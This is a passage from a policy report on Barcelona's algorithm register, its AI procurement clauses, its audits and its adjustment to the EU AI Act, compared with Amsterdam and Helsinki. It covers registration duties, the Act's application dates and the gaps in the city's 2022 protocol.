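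A register can improve an official's work even if few residents visit it, which partly answers Cath and Jansen's warning of "ethics theater". But the effect would probably fade if officials came to believe nobody was checking. The body that runs a system usually writes its entry, and no one has to verify it. The Dutch ministry accepts that registration is only a starting point and has asked the government's audit service to examine how consistently organisations fill in their entries.

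### Barcelona's planned register

Barcelona's plan goes further than either existing register. In its 2026 strategy, Ajuntament de Barcelona says its Public Register of Algorithms should list every system's purpose, scope, data, rules of use, timetable and risks, regardless of risk level. The city would also add the Advisory Council's impact studies, the audit reports and the closing report. Researchers could then read an assessment without the freedom of information request that Bits of Freedom needed.

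In January 2023 the city announced that the shared Eurocities model would come into operation that year and let people look up the data used to train a system, its legal framework and its human supervision (Ajuntament de Barcelona's *A transparent and ethical municipal register for algorithms to improve public services* (2023)). The city probably missed that date. Web searches turn up no live register, opening date or number of entries, although a register could exist on the city's Transparency Portal, where the 2026 strategy proposes to publish the information. In March 2026 the city wrote that it still had to update the register's design, and its list of achievements from 2021 to 2023 mentions only its part in developing the common standard. The strategy doesn't make clear whether the city already keeps a register internally.

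For now, residents have to rely on what the city chooses to describe in its policy documents. The 2026 strategy usefully reports that MARIO, a program that sorts residents' complaints, now classifies more than 85% of them correctly, up from 50%. Helsinki's parking entry has no such figure. But the strategy presents a selection of systems the city is proud of, and anyone curious about another one has to ask, as the organisation that wanted to know about the police tool RVD-BCN did.

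The Catalan government has published its own register. According to AOC's *The Government promotes the transparència of algorithms with a new public registry*, it covers AI systems as well as deterministic algorithms with a significant effect on official decisions and people's rights. It is limited to the Catalan government and its public sector, so it does not replace a municipal register, but it gives Barcelona a nearby example of a register with a broad definition.

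Barcelona also plans a separate list of approved AI applications, and its staff would not be allowed to use any others. If the city enforces that rule, it could use the list to find tools that departments never submitted to the 2022 protocol and add the relevant ones to the public register.

### The EU database

Article 71 of the AI Act provides for a database of high-risk systems, and Article 49 sets out who must register. Under the 2024 text, the provider of a system listed in Annex III must register itself and the system before marketing it or putting it into service. A public body that deploys the system must then register its own use, with a summary of its fundamental rights impact assessment. Under Article 26, a public body may not use a high-risk system if it finds that the system is missing from the database.

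The public will be able to read most entries. Peljto and colleagues note that systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a non-public section. High-risk systems in critical infrastructure, such as safety components in road traffic management, are registered nationally.

The 2024 text also requires a provider to register an Annex III system that it considers exempt from the high-risk rules. This would help a city question a supplier that claims an exemption. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed abolishing this duty, so officials should check the amended Article 49 before relying on it.

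In June 2026, Peljto and colleagues wrote that the database was still unavailable. The duty to register applies only to high-risk systems, and this year's amendments postponed the rules for Annex III systems until December 2027, so a city probably has nothing to register before then.

Once the database is running, it will overlap only partly with city registers:

| System | City register | EU database |
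|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam's form for a benefit for self-employed people, which uses a decision tree | Listed | Probably not, if the tree only applies fixed rules |
| Helsinki's parking chatbot | Listed | No, because it is not high-risk |
| AI that ranks applicants for city jobs | Only if the city chooses to list it | Yes, in the public section |
| AI that municipal police use to assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime | Possible under Barcelona's plan | Yes, in the non-public section |

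The most worrying of these gaps concerns Amsterdam's benefit form. Depending on the applicant's answers, the form can award the benefit automatically or send the application to an employee for investigation, so an error in its rules could affect someone's income. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 widen the gap because they list linear and logistic regression as examples of systems that are not AI, while Barcelona's protocol counts regression models as algorithms. But the guidelines treat expert systems as AI, so some rule-based programs might still qualify.

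Barcelona has a particular reason to open its own register, because it runs a municipal police force. If RVD-BCN is AI, its entry in the EU database will probably be in the non-public section, and if it is not AI, it will have no entry there. Either way, residents could look it up only in a register that the city publishes.

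## Contracts, audits and Barcelona's adjustment to the AI Act

Barcelona had not finished adapting its rules to the AI Act by March 2026. In its 2022 protocol, the city promised to adapt its procedure to the final text of the Act, which the EU adopted in June 2024. In its March 2026 strategy, the city wrote that the adaptation was still necessary. It may have revised the protocol internally since then, but as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have published a new protocol, ordinance or set of contract clauses.

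The protocol ties its risk categories to whatever the EU enacts, so the Technical AI Office can apply the final categories without revising the protocol. But the list printed in the municipal gazette summarises the Commission's 2021 proposal, and officials who rely on that list will make mistakes. The proposal did not exempt listed systems that pose little risk. It also lacked the fundamental rights impact assessment and the requirement that public bodies register their use of high-risk systems. The EU's legislators added both during the negotiations, so the protocol omits the two duties that will probably create the most work for a city.

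### How a contract binds the supplier

Barcelona buys much of its AI, so keeping many of its promises to residents depends on what its suppliers agree to do. Under the protocol, the IMI, the municipal IT institute, includes standard clauses in the tender documents for every algorithmic system it buys. Some clauses apply at every risk level and others only to high-risk systems.

The data clauses apply to every system. A supplier must collect, analyse and organise data by a sound method, remove any discriminatory bias it can demonstrate, and warn the city promptly if it cannot remove it. But if the city provides the data, the city remains responsible for how its staff collected them. This is fair to suppliers but risky for the city. Amsterdam, for example, trained Smart Check on its own past investigations. If those were biased, a clause like Barcelona's would have made Amsterdam responsible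 for how it had collected the data.

The city holds all rights over the data, and the supplier must destroy the data or hand it over when the contract ends. The supplier may sell the software to other customers if the city has not bought the intellectual property and the code contains no data from the contract.

The quality requirement for high-risk systems is less realistic. Under it, a system must have no defects and must produce the result it was designed for, but a model that learns from data will always make some errors. MARIO, the city's complaint sorter, gets more than 85% of complaints right, and a supplier and the city could disagree about whether its errors count as "defects". A contract that set a minimum accuracy, overall and for each affected group, would be easier to enforce.

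The protocol also divides transparency into three kinds, all mandatory for high-risk systems and required "as far as possible" for others:

- *Procedural transparency* covers the choices and assumptions behind a system, the categories of data, the role of people, and the risks and remedies. The city may publish this information, which must be detailed enough to trace the cause of any harm.
- *Technical transparency* covers the source code, the training data, the choice of model and its parameters, and its performance. This material is for the auditor and stays confidential.
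- *Explainability* concerns individual results. The supplier must identify the main factors behind a result and what would have to change in the input to produce a different one.

The third kind matters most to a resident who is refused a service, because it could support an appeal. It is also the easiest to lose, because the city and the supplier can agree on an exception if an explanation is technically unfeasible or unnecessary, and the protocol does not define "unnecessary". Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 86 of the Act will let people demand an explanation of certain decisions from the city itself. If the city has waived the supplier's duty to explain, it may be unable to answer them. The new clauses should rule out such exceptions for any system that Article 86 covers.

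The supplier of a high-risk system must carry out a risk management strategy and keep it up to date. If the supplier sells a finished product, it must prove that it has already done this.

### From Amsterdam's clauses to Barcelona's

Amsterdam wrote its standard clauses before the AI Act existed. Procurement experts working with the European Commission later adapted them into EU model clauses, first published in 2023 and updated in March 2025 to match the final Act. The model clauses have a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. Public buyers can voluntarily attach either version to a contract.

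Barcelona also started from Amsterdam's clauses. Its procurement staff were drafting a local version in December 2022, but in March 2026 the city still listed its approval as a future action. The delay is hard to understand, since usable EU clauses had existed for more than two years. Barcelona could have attached them in the meantime and added its own terms later. It may have done so in individual tenders, which the protocol does not prevent.

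In its 2026 strategy, Ajuntament de Barcelona wants a local version of the clauses so that it can comply with the Act, protect its control over technology and data, and avoid dependence on a single supplier. It also plans clauses for contracts that are not about AI. For example, a company that runs a call centre for the city might use AI to summarise residents' calls. The 2022 protocol would probably miss this use because it covers algorithmic systems that the city tenders or pilots. As more suppliers use AI in ordinary work, the clauses for non-AI contracts could become more important than those for AI systems.

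If Barcelona becomes the provider of a high-risk system by modifying or repurposing a product, it needs technical information that it may be able to get only from the original supplier. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the adopted Digital Omnibus, amends the Act to require the original provider to supply documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. This duty does not apply if the provider has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Suppliers have an obvious reason to include that restriction in their terms, so a city that might repurpose a product should negotiate the supplier's cooperation before it signs.

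### The yearly audit

Under the protocol, an outside body audits a system every year it is in operation. The audit section is labelled "high risk", but its text applies to every system the city puts out to tender. The data quality section, which covers all risk levels, also relies on a yearly audit. The text therefore gives more support to auditing all tendered systems than to auditing only high-risk ones, but the city would then have to pay for audits of harmless chatbots. The revised protocol should specify which systems need an audit.

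The city pays the supplier nothing extra for the work these duties require. Someone still has to pay the auditor, presumably the city, since the IMI leads the hiring. Suppliers can also include the expected work in their bids, so the audit is unlikely to be free for the city.

Another weakness is that the city must destroy the confidential technical material after the audit. If a resident challenges a two-year-old decision and the supplier has since updated the model, the city may not be able to reconstruct how the system worked at the time. It would be safer to keep each audited version in secure storage, perhaps with the auditor, until the appeal period ends.

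It is unclear whether any audit has taken place. The strategy's list of achievements from 2021 to 2023 includes committees, an observatory and an inventory of possible uses of AI, but no completed audit or impact study. This is only weak evidence that none took place, because the protocol took effect near the end of that period and a system has to be running before anyone can audit it. The city intends to put audit reports in its planned public register, which would show whether any audits have been done.

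The city plans to broaden its audits, which in 2022 mainly checked the supplier. Under the 2026 strategy, audits would also examine whether the city followed its own procedure when it decided to use a system. The city would have to publish the results, whereas at present it only has the right to publish an audit's conclusions. If the auditor is independent of the body it audits, this would be the first regular check on departments that skip a step.

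Bias audits also face a legal obstacle. The amended Act allows deployers to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect bias. One condition is that no other party may receive or access the data. It is uncertain whether an auditor working for the city counts as another party. The safest solution may be for the auditor to write the tests and the city to run them, as Amsterdam did for the journalists who investigated Smart Check.

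### When the Act's duties begin

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay the rules for high-risk AI systems until suppliers had technical standards to work with. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, the rules would have applied six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards and compliance tools were available. They would have applied by December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest, depending on the type of system. Parliament and the Council rejected the link to standards and tools and kept only the dates. Cities therefore have more time than under the 2024 text and can plan their tenders around a known deadline.

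As of December 2026, the main dates for a city are:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans, and the duty to promote AI literacy among staff |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency about chatbots and some AI-generated content |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI for sexual deepfakes without consent and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including the fundamental rights impact assessment |
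| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The amendments did not change the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, so some of Barcelona's AI is already subject to the Act. For example, the city uses chatbots on web pages about social benefits. If it had them developed and runs them under its own name, it must make sure that users know they are talking to a machine.

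The final text also keeps the literacy duty, in a weaker form. The Commission wanted to remove it from providers and deployers altogether. Providers and deployers must still take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but they need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

Under the amendments, providers must still register systems that they consider exempt from the high-risk rules, a duty that the Commission wanted to abolish. The entry is shorter, and providers no longer have to summarise their grounds for claiming the exemption, although they must still document their assessment and show it to the authorities on request. A city can look up which exemption a supplier claims, but it will have to ask the supplier for the reasoning, which it can do in the tender.

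#### Systems already in use

Article 111 generally exempts high-risk systems that were on the market or in use before the new rules begin, unless their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

If Barcelona's social services algorithm, which is already in use, counts as high-risk under Annex III, the city would have until August 2030 to meet the Act's requirements, as long as the design stays the same. If the city redesigns it significantly in 2028, the requirements would apply then. The rule gives cities a reason to launch systems before December 2027 and to put off improving them afterwards, even when residents need a flawed system fixed.

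The exemption may also cover some later purchases. According to a recital to the amendments, it depends on when the first unit of a given type and model reached the market, so a city that buys an unchanged older product in 2028 might have until 2030 as well. Barcelona's protocol does not have this gap, because the Technical AI Office must request an impact study for every new high-risk system before the tender, however old the product is.

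### What the protocol covers and what it omits

The amendments left the main list of deployer duties in Article 26 unchanged. The table compares these duties, and the others that matter most to a public deployer, with the text of the 2022 protocol. Departments may already do some of what the protocol omits.

| Duty under the Act | 2022 protocol | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid banned uses | Meets | The city refuses requests with an unacceptable risk |
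| Support staff's AI literacy | Omits | The protocol has no training step |
| Follow the provider's instructions and put competent people in charge | Partly meets | The impact study examines oversight, but no one has to appoint or train the overseers |
| Use relevant and representative input data | Partly meets | The clauses bind the supplier, but there is no equivalent check on data from the city |
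| Monitor the system, suspend it if necessary and report serious incidents | Partly meets | There are yearly audits, but no procedure for suspension or reporting |
| Keep the system's logs for at least six months | Omits | The protocol mentions logs only in its summary of the EU proposal |
| Inform staff before using a high-risk system in their workplace | Omits | The protocol has no such step |
| Tell people that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them | Partly meets | The planned register informs the public in general |
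| Assess data protection risks where the law requires it | Meets | The protocol includes data protection checks at every stage |
| Assess the effect on fundamental rights | Partly meets | The impact study covers similar ground, but before there is a product to assess |
| Register the city's use in the EU database | Omits | The protocol provides only for a city register |
| Explain individual decisions | Partly meets | The supplier must help, but the contract can waive this |
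| Disclose deepfakes and some AI-written public information | Omits | The protocol has no labelling step |

Most of the gaps concern the period after launch. Barcelona designed its protocol around procurement, so it covers the steps before the contract and the supplier's duties in detail. The Act gives the deployer more duties while the system is running. Barcelona could close several gaps easily by adding a short rule, such as one on storing logs or notifying staff, and having someone enforce it. Human oversight will be harder, because it requires trained employees with enough time to question the system's output.

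In other respects the protocol requires more than the Act. The Act does not require a deployer to justify its choice of an algorithm, get an independent study before the tender, bring in outside auditors every year or write a closing report with an updated impact study. The protocol also covers simple rule-based programs. A revision that merely copied the Act's requirements would weaken Barcelona's rules.

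### What Barcelona plans for 2026 to 2028

The strategy's plan for the protocol covers most of the larger gaps. Barcelona's city council intends to define its duties as provider and as deployer, provide for transparency, create a procedure for the fundamental rights assessment and add registration in the EU database. The council can save some work on the assessment because the amended Article 27 lets deployers refer to their data protection assessment or copy parts of it. The EU's AI Office must also produce a questionnaire for deployers to fill in.

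The Advisory Council would follow high-risk systems throughout their life cycle and help inform the public about them. The strategy does not propose to make the council's opinions binding. The council's influence would still grow, because its experts could see after launch whether the department had followed their advice.

The updated e-government ordinance could change more for residents. It would set criteria for the services in which the city may use AI, a procedure for deciding on each use, and rules on human oversight. The city is also considering giving residents the right to refuse AI personalisation of a service and to request human supervision. Whether AI may make a decision alone is a difficult question for the drafters. A municipal decree of June 2022 regulates administrative acts that the city carries out entirely electronically, with no employee directly involved, and the city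 considers it fully applicable to AI. But the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *Guía para la adopción ética de la inteligencia artificial* (2026), issued in November for Spanish public administrations, starts from the principle that the final administrative decision always belongs to a person. If Barcelona follows the guide, it will have to limit what the decree allows AI to do.

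The institute Barcelona Innovació i Tecnologia (BIT), which appears to have taken over the IMI's role, would lead all this. Its manager would chair a new executive committee, and BIT would coordinate the strategy and monitor its own progress. The city also wants to create an AI office there, "as the 2021 measure already foresaw", but the 2022 protocol describes the IMI's Technical AI Office as an existing body that rates the risk of every request. The new office may have a wider role, or the old one may never have become fully operational, in which case it is unclear who has been assigning the risk ratings.

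The strategy has a budget of about €9.4 million, with €2.4 million for 2026, €3.9 million for 2027 and €3.1 million for 2028. That averages roughly €250,000 for each of the 37 actions, which also include public training, shared data platforms and measures to reduce AI's energy use. Audits could use a large part of the budget. Amsterdam paid Deloitte €35,000 for its work on Smart Check. At that price, thirty audits a year would cost just over €1 million, more than a quarter of the 2027 budget, although departments might pay for them from their own funds.

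The city has promised indicators for every objective and action but did not include them in the strategy, so outsiders will find it hard to judge progress at first. It wants a plan for new uses of AI in all its departments to start within the strategy's first weeks. The ideas include assistants for business licences and tools for handling phone calls or emergency services. AI that ranks emergency calls is on the Act's high-risk list. Unless the protocol is revised first, the city will choose some of its most sensitive systems under the 2022 version.

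### How Amsterdam and Helsinki are placed

Amsterdam starts with more practical experience. It has used its own contract clauses for years, has tested a high-risk model on real applicants, and lists algorithms in a national register that separates high-risk AI from other "impactful" algorithms. Its weakness is in assessments. Few of its register entries mention the Dutch human rights assessment, and the city will need a similar one for each high-risk system it uses.

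Helsinki may have less to do if its register accurately reflects the AI it uses. The main duty for chatbots that answer general questions is transparency, which has applied since August. The city's trials with aerial images and property records need closer review, because a trial can become part of official decisions without anyone reclassifying it.

### What cities can add, and what limits them

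Much of the research on how cities govern AI comes from people who work with those cities. CIDOB, which wrote the 2024 briefing on the Act for local governments, runs the Global Observatory of Urban AI in partnership with Barcelona, Amsterdam and London. The observatory's atlas collects projects worldwide that are in line with its ethical principles. It is a good source of ideas for officials, but because projects are selected for following these principles, the atlas cannot be used to estimate how often cities follow them or how often their projects fail.

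The more critical studies, by Cath and Jansen, Bits of Freedom and Lighthouse Reports, concern Dutch cities. Barcelona will be harder to study in the same way until it publishes its register entries, impact studies and audits. The Dutch cities have received more criticism partly because they have disclosed more, so a lack of scandals in Barcelona is not good evidence that its protocol works.

Unlike the Act, a city can decide that a service does not need an algorithm, consult the people affected before spending any money, and apply the same safeguards to a points table as to a neural network. As a customer, it can also demand information that a supplier has no legal duty to publish. A group of cities using the same clauses would have more bargaining power than Barcelona alone, which gives Barcelona a good reason to stay close to the EU model.

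Staffing is probably the tightest limit. In its strategy, the city recognises that it needs to attract people with AI skills, train its existing employees and depend less on outside firms. Without skilled staff, a department cannot tell whether a supplier's risk report is sound. The city also has little power over companies it does not buy from. The AI Act harmonises the rules across the EU market and generally prevents national restrictions on AI systems that comply with it, so an ordinance that banned a lawful private system from Barcelona could fail in court. The city has a much stronger legal position when it sets conditions for its own purchases and staff, as long as the conditions in a tender relate to the contract and are proportionate.
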